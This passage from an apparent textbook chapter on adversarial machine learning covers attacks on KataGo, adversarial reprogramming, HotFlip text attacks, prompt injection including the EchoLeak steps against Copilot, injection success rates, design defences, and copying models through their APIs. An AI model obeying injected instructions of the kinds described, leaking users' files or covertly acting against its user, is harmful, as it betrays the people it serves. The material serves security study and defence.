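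In one test, a simulated humanoid robot tried to run past another to a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The trained attacker stopped it in 86% by lying on the ground in contorted positions. The attacker had trained for less than 3% as long as the runner.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the attacker's position from the runner by replacing it with a constant value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the attacker, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker. So the attacker had won through what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way. Unusual behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, since a blocker that moved at random or not at all stopped it less than 1% of the time.

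Robots with more complicated bodies were easier to attack, but observing too many numbers at once may not explain the weakness. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found similar failures in simple settings where a few numbers describe everything. Another possible explanation was that the robots weren't very good at their games, and researchers could test this with KataGo.

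### Training an attacker against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and an opponent who fills them all captures the group. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, KataGo usually runs a tree search, which uses the network to explore thousands of possible continuations.

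Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze the strongest KataGo network of the time and trained a second network to beat it. With φ for the attacker's parameters and θ for KataGo's, their problem was:

choose φ to maximize the attacker's chance of winning, with θ fixed.

The attacker's network is trained in the ordinary way, but KataGo's weights never change. The attacker can affect KataGo only through its inputs, which are board positions, and the feasible set is whatever the rules of Go allow. Wang and colleagues built one position by hand that people find easy to win as Black, but when KataGo played it against itself, Black lost 40% of the games. An attacker can't place such a position on the board directly and has to reach it through a game in which KataGo chooses its own replies.

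The researchers assumed gray-box access, so the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights or compute gradients through it. The attacker's network started with random weights and trained only on its own moves. Since it would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, the researchers first trained it against early versions from KataGo's published training history. Each time it won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually to one that searched more.

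The attacker also used tree search, but with a different model of its opponent. An ordinary program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does. The attacker's search instead drew KataGo's moves from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network. Suppose a trap works only if KataGo fails to defend against it. An ordinary search would reject the trap because it predicts a defense. If KataGo's network fails to defend 90% of the time, the attacker's search gives the trap a 90% chance of winning.

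This method predicts KataGo's moves exactly only when KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's entire search at each of its simulated turns, but that multiplies the computation by the size of the search. The main attacker used the simpler version and searched 600 positions per move.

### What it cost and how often it won

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules then count every stone on the board, including hopeless ones that human players would agree to remove. KataGo passed when it was far ahead by human standards but behind under these rules. It had trained on these rules, so passing was a real mistake, though it depended on a technicality. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result,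 the attacker lost every game.

The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. The table shows the new attacker's results against the unpatched KataGo.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

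Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman when it searches a little over 128 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, but in five games it lost, they returned to the last position from which it could have won and had it search a billion positions. It chose a losing move in all five.

The attack took about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), or 14% of the researchers' estimate for KataGo's own training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later revised that share to 10%. An attacker with a large enough budget could train a better Go player, but this adversary ranked as a novice after playing over 2,300 games on a public Go server.

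### The ring

The attacker starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker builds a wall around the outside of the ring. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside it or breaking through the wall, and even a player with a few months' experience might see how. But KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

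David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties again and rate the group as safe. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring shape itself causes the error. They changed the color of one stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring but changed the true score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The result fits Wu's explanation but doesn't confirm its details.

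Rings rarely come up in normal play, so KataGo got little training on them, but an attacker can set one up in game after game.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the ring to beat several leading Go programs.

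The trained attacker transferred less well to other superhuman programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted its new opponents' moves, whereas a person who understands the ring can adjust to a different opponent.

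### Three defenses

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker no longer won when KataGo used a moderate search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, still using a ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested later networks from this program, along with two defenses of their own. The first was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The second defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighboring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

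The table shows results for newly trained attackers. Compute is the attacker's total as a share of the defended program's.

| Defense | Attacker's method | Compute | Win rate (positions searched per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
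| Nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The gift attack was new. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article from the researchers' institute, explains that KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then tries to take one back. The rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position, and the attacker uses the delay to revive a group that had seemed lost. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks such moves as illegal.

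Each defense worked well against the attackers it was trained on. After Wu added the gift and the newer ring to KataGo's practice games, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to zero and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3%. But a slightly different ring then worked, though a person would see all these rings as the same trick with the same remedy. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network while it was playing without search.

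Nine rounds of training did make KataGo harder to beat. Separately trained attackers did well against it when its searches were short, but won only 4% to 5% of games when it searched 4,096 positions. The training also made KataGo slightly weaker overall, and the original version won 66% of games against the hardened one. The attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defenses. Mądry and colleagues could find a new attack on a photograph in seven gradient steps, but here each new attacker took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days, so training against a wide variety of them would take a great deal of computation.

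The attack on the transformer is weaker evidence that beating a program takes less computation than training one. The attacker used more computation in total than the program it beat, mostly inherited from the original attack, and anyone with that much computation could have trained a comparable program. The result does show that convolution isn't the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play is a cause, because an opponent with the same blind spots never learns to exploit them. They haven't tested this directly.

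### Measuring the worst case in other games

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent wins against that player than against perfect play. Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. An opponent can't gain anything on average against perfect play, so this player's exploitability is 0.25. The same player still gains an average of 0.25 per round against someone who always plays scissors.

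*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes exploitability exactly and warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs. In games as large as Go, researchers have to train an attacker instead, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability because a better attacker may exist. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method and finds that a policy trained alone is easier to exploit than almost all those trained in two-player games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that card-game programs closely matched in direct play were 28 points apart against a trained attacker, though it ran the attack only once per program.

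Cooperative games need a different definition of an attack, since a partner can always ruin the result by refusing to help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore searches for partners that behave sensibly but still cause failure. One program earned a reward of 240 when paired with a copy of itself but 4.6 with such a partner, because it relied on both players moving clockwise around each other.

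Some researchers change what the attacker controls. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches, without training an opponent, for game settings in which a program fails. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker removes some of the victim's available moves in poker and other games. That attacker has far more power than any ordinary player, so its success is weaker evidence about normal play.

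### Was Go an unusually easy target?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A single mistake can lose a game, and every game gives the attacker a clear result to learn from. Their attacker also played about a million practice games, with no penalty for losing, against a copy of KataGo that couldn't adapt. An operator who limited the number of games or kept updating the program would make such an attack much harder. The ring also needs space, and the original attacker won only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

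The access was realistic for KataGo, however, because anyone can download it. Closed programs have some protection against a trained attacker, but not against a person who has learned the ring from an open program. The objection about scoring rules applies only to the passing trick, since Pelrine used the ring under normal playing conditions.

In other ways, Go should have favored the defender. As Tseng and colleagues point out, the attacker has few options at each turn, and KataGo learned by playing an opponent that was trying to win. Its average play is also far above human level, which in 2024 was not true of image classifiers or language models. No program can play a game as complex as Go perfectly, so KataGo was bound to have weaknesses. But it was surprising that an attacker could find one with a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo, and that amateurs could easily have avoided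 it.

These results don't show whether other training methods would do better. Programs for poker and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, use methods designed to approach unexploitable play, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying such methods in Go. They tested only some of KataGo's networks, which have included larger and stronger ones since May 2024. But getting stronger through self-play alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. As their transformer program trained, it became stronger but lost more often to the original attacker.

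## Inputs that give a fixed model a different task

The attacker in Go wanted KataGo to play badly, but other attackers want a model to perform well at a task its owner never intended. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes and got them to count squares by putting a colored frame around each picture, without changing the weights.

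### A frame that makes a classifier count

The networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Each counting picture was 36 pixels wide and showed one to ten small squares. Elsayed and colleagues placed it in the middle of a 299-by-299-pixel image and filled the rest with the frame. They also arbitrarily assigned an ImageNet label to each count, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

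Write x for a counting picture, y for the correct count, ℓ(y) for the label that stands for that count, and δ for the frame. The attacker's problem is:

choose δ to minimize the average over (x, y) of [−log P(ℓ(y) | x + δ; θ)], with θ fixed,

plus a penalty on large values to reduce overfitting. The expression in brackets is the usual loss for training a classifier. The attacker needs white-box access to compute its gradient, and uses the gradient to adjust only the pixels of the frame. Once the search is over, the attacker puts the same frame around any new picture, reads the network's label and looks up the count. The owner's computer does nearly all the work.

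Here the attacker wants the network to supply answers the attacker doesn't know, whereas in the targeted attacks on photographs the attacker chose each image's label in advance. Like the stickers on the stop sign, the frame has to work on pictures that weren't used in the search. For the counting task, the frame has 264,315 adjustable values, and the search took 100,000 steps. This is an attack in that θ stays fixed, but it is otherwise ordinary training, with the adjustable numbers in the input instead of the model.

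The table gives the range of accuracy on new pictures across six network designs. Guessing would score about 10% on each task.

| New task | Networks trained on ImageNet | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% | not tested |
| Handwritten digits | 95.0% to 97.5% | 10.3% to 93.3% |
| Digits with scrambled pixels | 96.8% to 97.2% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6% to 69.1% | not tested |

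The scrambled digits look nothing like photographs, so the networks can't have been relying on a resemblance between the old task and the new one. Adversarial training didn't prevent the attack. An adversarially trained network scored 97.5% on digits after reprogramming, the same as its ordinary counterpart. Adversarial training protects against small changes to photographs, whereas the frame is a large change to something that isn't a photograph. The attack also worked, though less accurately, when Elsayed and colleagues made the frame smaller, made it fainter, or hid the whole task inside a normal photograph.

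### How an input can change the computation

A linear model can't be reprogrammed. Take the logistic classifier from the earlier examples, whose score is 2x₁ − x₂, and suppose the attacker puts the data in x₁ and the program in x₂. Changing x₂ raises or lowers every score by the same amount, which moves the cut-off between the classes, but no choice of x₂ can make a larger x₁ give a lower score. Reprogramming therefore requires a nonlinear model. Ordinary adversarial examples don't, since the fast gradient sign method works perfectly on this classifier.

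An added input can give a fixed network a different task only if the network is nonlinear. Many networks consist largely of units that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Two such units can together compute |x + δ|, where x is the data and δ is the added input. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when this value is above 5, and x lies between −1 and 1. With δ = 5, the network outputs "yes" for positive x. With δ = −5, the same weights output "yes" for negative x.

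*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) proves that an attacker can make two-layer networks with random weights perform a simple two-class task. Some units in the first layer happen to push the output toward the right answer, and others push it toward the wrong one. The attacker's program leaves the helpful units alone and lowers the inputs to the unhelpful ones so that they contribute less. If the network is no wider than its input, and the input is large enough, the attacker can bring the accuracy as close to 100% as they like.

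That result is hard to reconcile with the last column of the table, where five of the six untrained networks scored between 10% and 45% on digits and only one reached 93%. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original task matters, though they suspected that the untrained networks did poorly simply because their random weights were badly scaled. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) reprogrammed surname classifiers to classify questions and Arabic tweets, and also had less success with untrained networks.

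Englert and Lazić's experiments suggest that random networks had been hard to reprogram because of unsuitable starting values in their batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. With suitable values, and with those layers and the random weights kept fixed, all six designs could classify digits almost as well as the trained networks had. Accuracy was lower in several cases on two harder sets of images. Englert and Lazić also prove that training on certain idealized datasets can make reprogramming fail, so training doesn't always make a network easier to repurpose.

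### Prompt tuning

Elsayed and colleagues worried about theft of computing power. A spammer might, for example, use the image classifier behind a photo service to solve the puzzles that keep bots from opening accounts. But much of the later work has used the method for beneficial purposes. Englert and Lazić list medical images, toxic molecules and time series among the applications.

Language models have a close equivalent. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few extra embeddings in front of the text and trained only those. They used T5, a language model from Google. With δ now standing for the extra embeddings, the problem is:

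choose δ to minimize the average over (x, y) of [−log P(y | δ, x; θ)], with θ fixed.

This is the same as the frame problem, and the only real difference is that T5 outputs words, so it doesn't need an arbitrary table of labels.

The largest T5 model has 11 billion parameters, while five extra embeddings for it contain 20,480 numbers. Lester and colleagues normally used 100 embeddings. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, prompt tuning did worse than full retraining in small models but matched it in the largest, which did well even with a single extra embedding. The owner can therefore keep one copy of the model, store a small set of embeddings for each task, and process requests for several tasks in the same batch.

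In the same year, *WARP* (2021) trained embeddings in much the same way and described the method as adversarial reprogramming. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) treats adversarial reprogramming, trained embeddings and ordinary written prompts as one operation, which adapts a fixed model by transforming its input and interpreting its output. The mathematics supports this. Whether a particular use is an attack depends on what the owner has allowed, as it did with the hat that fooled a people counter.

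In 2021, prompts found by search still worked better than prompts written by people. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and a written prompt containing a few examples, scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE. Lester and colleagues beat that score with a T5 model less than one two-hundredth the size, using embeddings found by search. They mostly couldn't interpret these embeddings, which don't have to match any real word. The model's owner can still use them, because the owner can feed in any numbers, but someone typing into a chatbot can send only text.

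### Searching over words

Text limits the search because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make an "a" slightly more like a "b". *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed that the gradient still helps an attacker choose which changes to try.

The method represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1, and the predicted rise in the loss is g_b − g_a, where g_a and g_b are the gradient's entries for the two characters at that place in the text. One forward pass and one backward pass give this prediction for every possible replacement at every place in the text.

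The gradient's prediction of how replacing a word changes the loss can be badly wrong, because the gradient is accurate only for small steps and a replacement can be a large one. Suppose a word's position along some line is e, the current word is at e = 0, and moving to e raises the loss by 4e − e². The slope at zero is 4, so the gradient predicts a rise of 4e, which is too high by e².

| Candidate word | Predicted rise in the loss | Actual rise |
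|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 4 | 3 |
| e = 2 | 8 | 4 |
| e = 5 | 20 | −5 |

The word with the best predicted effect makes the loss fall. With pixels, the attacker could take a smaller step in the same direction, but here a smaller step would not land on a word. The attacker has to use the gradient to shortlist candidate words, then run the model on them.

Replacements also affect one another, so Ebrahimi and colleagues keep the ten most promising combinations at each stage and recompute the gradient before adding another change. When they tested this on a classifier that sorts news articles into four sections, the classifier gave a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. Changing one letter in "mood" moved a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. People classified the altered articles only about two percentage points less accurately than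 the originals.

Replacing whole words was much harder, because a new word can change the correct answer, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacements to be near-synonyms and applied a few similar safeguards, one or two replacements fooled a review classifier on 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

An attacker who wants to give a language model a new task doesn't have to preserve the text's original meaning, but the search is still difficult. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that gradient methods work less well on text, that the space of possible inputs is too large to explore, and that the results are usually gibberish. People were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs, whereas in image classification gradient methods easily outperform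 people.

### Instructions and data in one channel

People do well at giving language models new tasks because developers train these models to follow written instructions. An attacker can often describe the new task in plain English, without computing gradients.

A prompt injection exploits this in applications that mix their own instructions with text from elsewhere. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score each CV. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows it. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate never has direct access to the system.

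If c is the application's instructions and d is the outside text, the attacker's problem is:

choose d′ in S(d) to maximize U(f(c, d′; θ)), with θ and c fixed.

The feasible set S(d) is whatever the attacker can get into the CV, email or web page, and U is still the attacker's objective. In Elsayed and colleagues' attack, one person supplied both the program and the data. Here the owner supplies a program, and the attacker hides a competing one in the data.

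Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects a name or a search term, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. Developers can label the data, train the model to prioritize the real instructions, or try to detect injections, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

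David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Ordinary software with this flaw can be fixed, but David C thinks developers should assume that some confusion will remain in a language model and design the rest of the system accordingly.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It can look through a user's emails and files for material relevant to a request. In January 2025, the security startup Aim Security reported a flaw that would have let an outsider steal some of that material by sending an email. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, gives an outline of the attack from Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss:

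1. The attacker sends the user an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions meant for Copilot.
2. Copilot reads the email in the background. The user doesn't have to open it or click on anything.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and collects sensitive information from internal files.
4. Copilot conceals where the instructions came from, so the user can't trace what happened.

The attacker also needs a way to get the information out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, compares the flaw to earlier ones in which a model put private data into a link to the attacker's server. Willison argues that any system is exposed if it combines access to private data, contact with malicious text and a means of sending data out. Copilot had all three, each of which is useful by itself. An assistant that couldn't read email or the user's files would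 be of little help in an office.

The attack reveals private information, but it is a "do" attack under the earlier classification because it takes that information from the user's mailbox and files, not from text the model memorized in training.

GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both assessments found that an attacker could strike over a network, without an account or any action by the user, and that the effect on confidentiality was high. Microsoft's score is higher because it also judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter some information. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

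The record classifies EchoLeak as injection, a category for software that fails to neutralize special characters or commands before passing text along. That category suits SQL, which has a definite list of these characters and commands. If David C is right, a language model has no such list, because any sentence might work as a command.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the problem. It made a first attempt in April, but further issues turned up in May. Gruss attributed part of the delay to how new this kind of flaw was. The record lists Copilot as the faulty product, and Microsoft repaired it. But Gruss sees the underlying weakness as agents using trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process", which could affect other companies' agents as well. Spring and colleagues raised the same difficulty in 2020, when they distinguished flaws in particular models from flaws in the methods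 that produce them.

### Success rates in 2026

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing websites or sending email. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested how easily outsiders could hijack an agent through the material it reads. The security company Gray Swan organized it with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

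Developers now publish their own test results. In the table, the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat, those for Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
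|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8%, rising to 78.6% with repeated attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% per attempt; 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31% before safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
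| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks in chat | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks hidden in outside content | 3.77% |

Most of these numbers can't be compared. The rise from 0% to 7.03% in coding might mean that Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than Opus 4.6, or that it faced a better attacker. Gray Swan's general test gives the cleanest comparison in the table, and Opus 5 cut the rate on it by more than half. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but adds that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

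Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with it even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. Real attackers also choose their scenarios and can look for weaknesses the testers missed.

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts. At 3.77%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 18 emails if the attempts were independent. Attempts on the same agent usually aren't, because an agent that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next. Even so, the Opus 4.6 figures show how much repeated attempts can help.

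OpenAI generated its direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it uses to attack its other models automatically. This partly addresses Rando and colleagues' complaint about automated search, because a language model can write and revise attacks in ordinary sentences without relying on gradients.

### Deciding what counts as success

Counting successes was easy with image classifiers, because the label was either right or wrong and the change was either within 8 levels or not. Rando and colleagues argue that language models lack both of these clear tests. Developers want answers to be helpful and harmless, and whether an answer is either one is a matter of judgment. Researchers nearly always let the attacker send any text, and then have to decide which successes are interesting. For example, getting a model to repeat a harmful sentence by asking it to do so doesn't reveal a new weakness.

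Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, which creates further problems. Some judges count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. An attack may fool the judge as well as the target. A defense could also use the same judge internally to block every answer the judge flags, which would earn a perfect score without making anyone safer. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe, but it is also useless.

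Closed models are also harder to study because their owners update them without notice, so a result from March may describe a version that no longer exists in April.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers disagree. One argument is that the work has become messier because it now deals with real security problems instead of toy ones. Another is that blocking a forbidden behavior may be simpler than classifying every image correctly, since the model only has to avoid that behavior, whatever the context. For research meant to advance understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend small, formal problems, arguing that if researchers can't solve those, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

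Prompt injection seems easier to define than most attacks on language models, because a tester can check whether the agent sent an email or opened a file and doesn't have to judge how harmful a paragraph is. Some cases are still ambiguous. If a user asks an assistant to handle whatever a colleague's email requests, the assistant should follow the instructions in that email, but the same instructions in a stranger's email could be an attack.

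### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Researchers have repeatedly used adaptive attacks to defeat published defenses for language models. An alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text, and to limit what can happen when it does. David C considers *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, one of the first major publications on this approach.

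*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, states that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Ordinary software has to enforce this, because a rule written in the prompt is just more input text, and the model may not follow it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the time of Thursday's meeting in their email and send it to Anna. A system designed on this principle could work as follows:

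1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a plan: find the email about the meeting, extract a time, send the time to Anna.
2. Ordinary software carries out the plan. To extract the time, it passes the email to a second language model that has no access to tools.
3. The software checks that the answer is a time and nothing else, and sends it to Anna.

A malicious email can make the second model return the wrong time. It can't add a recipient or open another file, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. S(d) is no smaller and θ is no more robust, but the attacker can now influence only which time the model returns.

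The plan is harder to protect if the email also supplies Anna's address. The software could then record where each piece of information came from, and ask the user before sending anything private to an address taken from a stranger's message. David C recommends a simpler rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Once a model reads someone's text, it keeps only the privileges that person has. A stranger has no right to search a company's files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak at its third step.

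These restrictions make an agent less flexible. An assistant that fixes its plan in advance can't deal with an email whose contents determine what needs doing next, and frequent requests for approval defeat much of the purpose of an agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this tradeoff. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against attack, so they ask which narrower agents can be both useful and resistant.

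These designs also protect a system's actions better than its answers. The recruiter's system produces only a score, and the CV has to influence that score, so removing the model's access to tools wouldn't stop a candidate's hidden line from raising it. For cases like this, David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

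## Copying a model from its answers

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters secret and return only answers to customers' inputs. Every answer depends on the parameters, so a customer who chooses queries carefully can carry out two kinds of reveal attack. The customer can sometimes work out the parameters, and can often train a second model that behaves much like the first.

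### Finding a cheap way past a filter

A spammer can get past a spam filter without fully copying it. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examines how many test messages a spammer needs to find one that gets through and still sells the product. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can send others to a test account to see which arrive. The goal is to find an accepted message that weakens the spammer's ideal sales pitch as little as possible, or nearly as little as possible.

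If the filter is linear and its inputs can take any value, the spammer can work out its weights from these yes-or-no answers alone. Suppose the filter, like the toy classifier from earlier sections, blocks a message whenever 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero.

1. Find a blocked input and an accepted one that differ in a single feature, such as (1, 1) and (0, 1).
2. Keep halving the gap between them to find the boundary, which is at (0.5, 1).
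3. Raise the first feature by 1, to (1.5, 1), then raise the second until the filter accepts the message again, at (1.5, 3).

Raising x₂ by 2 canceled the effect of raising x₁ by 1, so the second weight is half the size of the first and has the opposite sign. The spammer can't learn more than this ratio from labels, because weights of (4, −2) would block the same messages. But the ratio is enough to find the easiest way past the filter, which is to change only the feature with the most weight relative to the effort of changing it.

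Spam filters often check only whether a word is present, so a spammer can't search by repeatedly halving the gap between two values. Lowd and Meek prove that finding out whether a given word can ever change such a filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But the spammer can do without this information by starting from the accepted message and undoing any difference from the ideal pitch that isn't needed to get past the filter. The spammer also swaps two differences for one wherever the message still gets through. When no such step is left, the message has at most twice as many differences as necessary.

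Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of about 23,000 words, the median attack took 261,000 queries and changed 23 words on one filter, and took 119,000 queries and changed 10 words on the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000 queries, with slightly more words changed. Some runs failed at the start because swapping words in the body of the email didn't change the filter's decision. In the rest, the number of changed words was never more than 50% above the minimum. A mail provider might well notice 10,000 test messages, but Lowd and Meek say that a spammer who used knowledge about email could manage with significantly fewer.

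### Solving for the parameters

By 2016, several companies were renting out machine-learning models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned precise probabilities along with the label. For a logistic classifier, each probability gives the attacker a linear equation in the unknown weights.

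In the earlier example, the attacker needed only two queries to copy the toy classifier because they knew it had no bias term, the constant that many models add to the score. An attacker who doesn't know this needs three.

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | The bias is 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 2 | The first weight is 2 |
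| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | The second weight is −1 |

Copying a logistic classifier with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it. The models that Tramèr and colleagues tested took 41 queries on average, and the copies gave the same answers as the originals on every input tried. The researchers also copied a digit classifier that they had trained on Amazon's service, which took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost about seven cents.

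BigML let customers charge others for using decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of tests, such as whether a loan is above a certain size. All inputs that reach the same endpoint get the same confidence value, so that value often identifies the endpoint. The attacker finds the threshold in a test by varying one feature at a time and noting where the value changes. This method recovered a credit-scoring tree with 26 endpoints in 1,150 queries, so anyone who wanted more predictions than that would have paid less by copying the tree first.

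The equations relating a neural network's parameters to its outputs aren't linear, so Tramèr and colleagues instead trained a copy by gradient descent to reproduce the target's probabilities. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, a copy trained with one query per parameter agreed with the target on 98.7% of test inputs, and five queries per parameter raised this to 99.96%.

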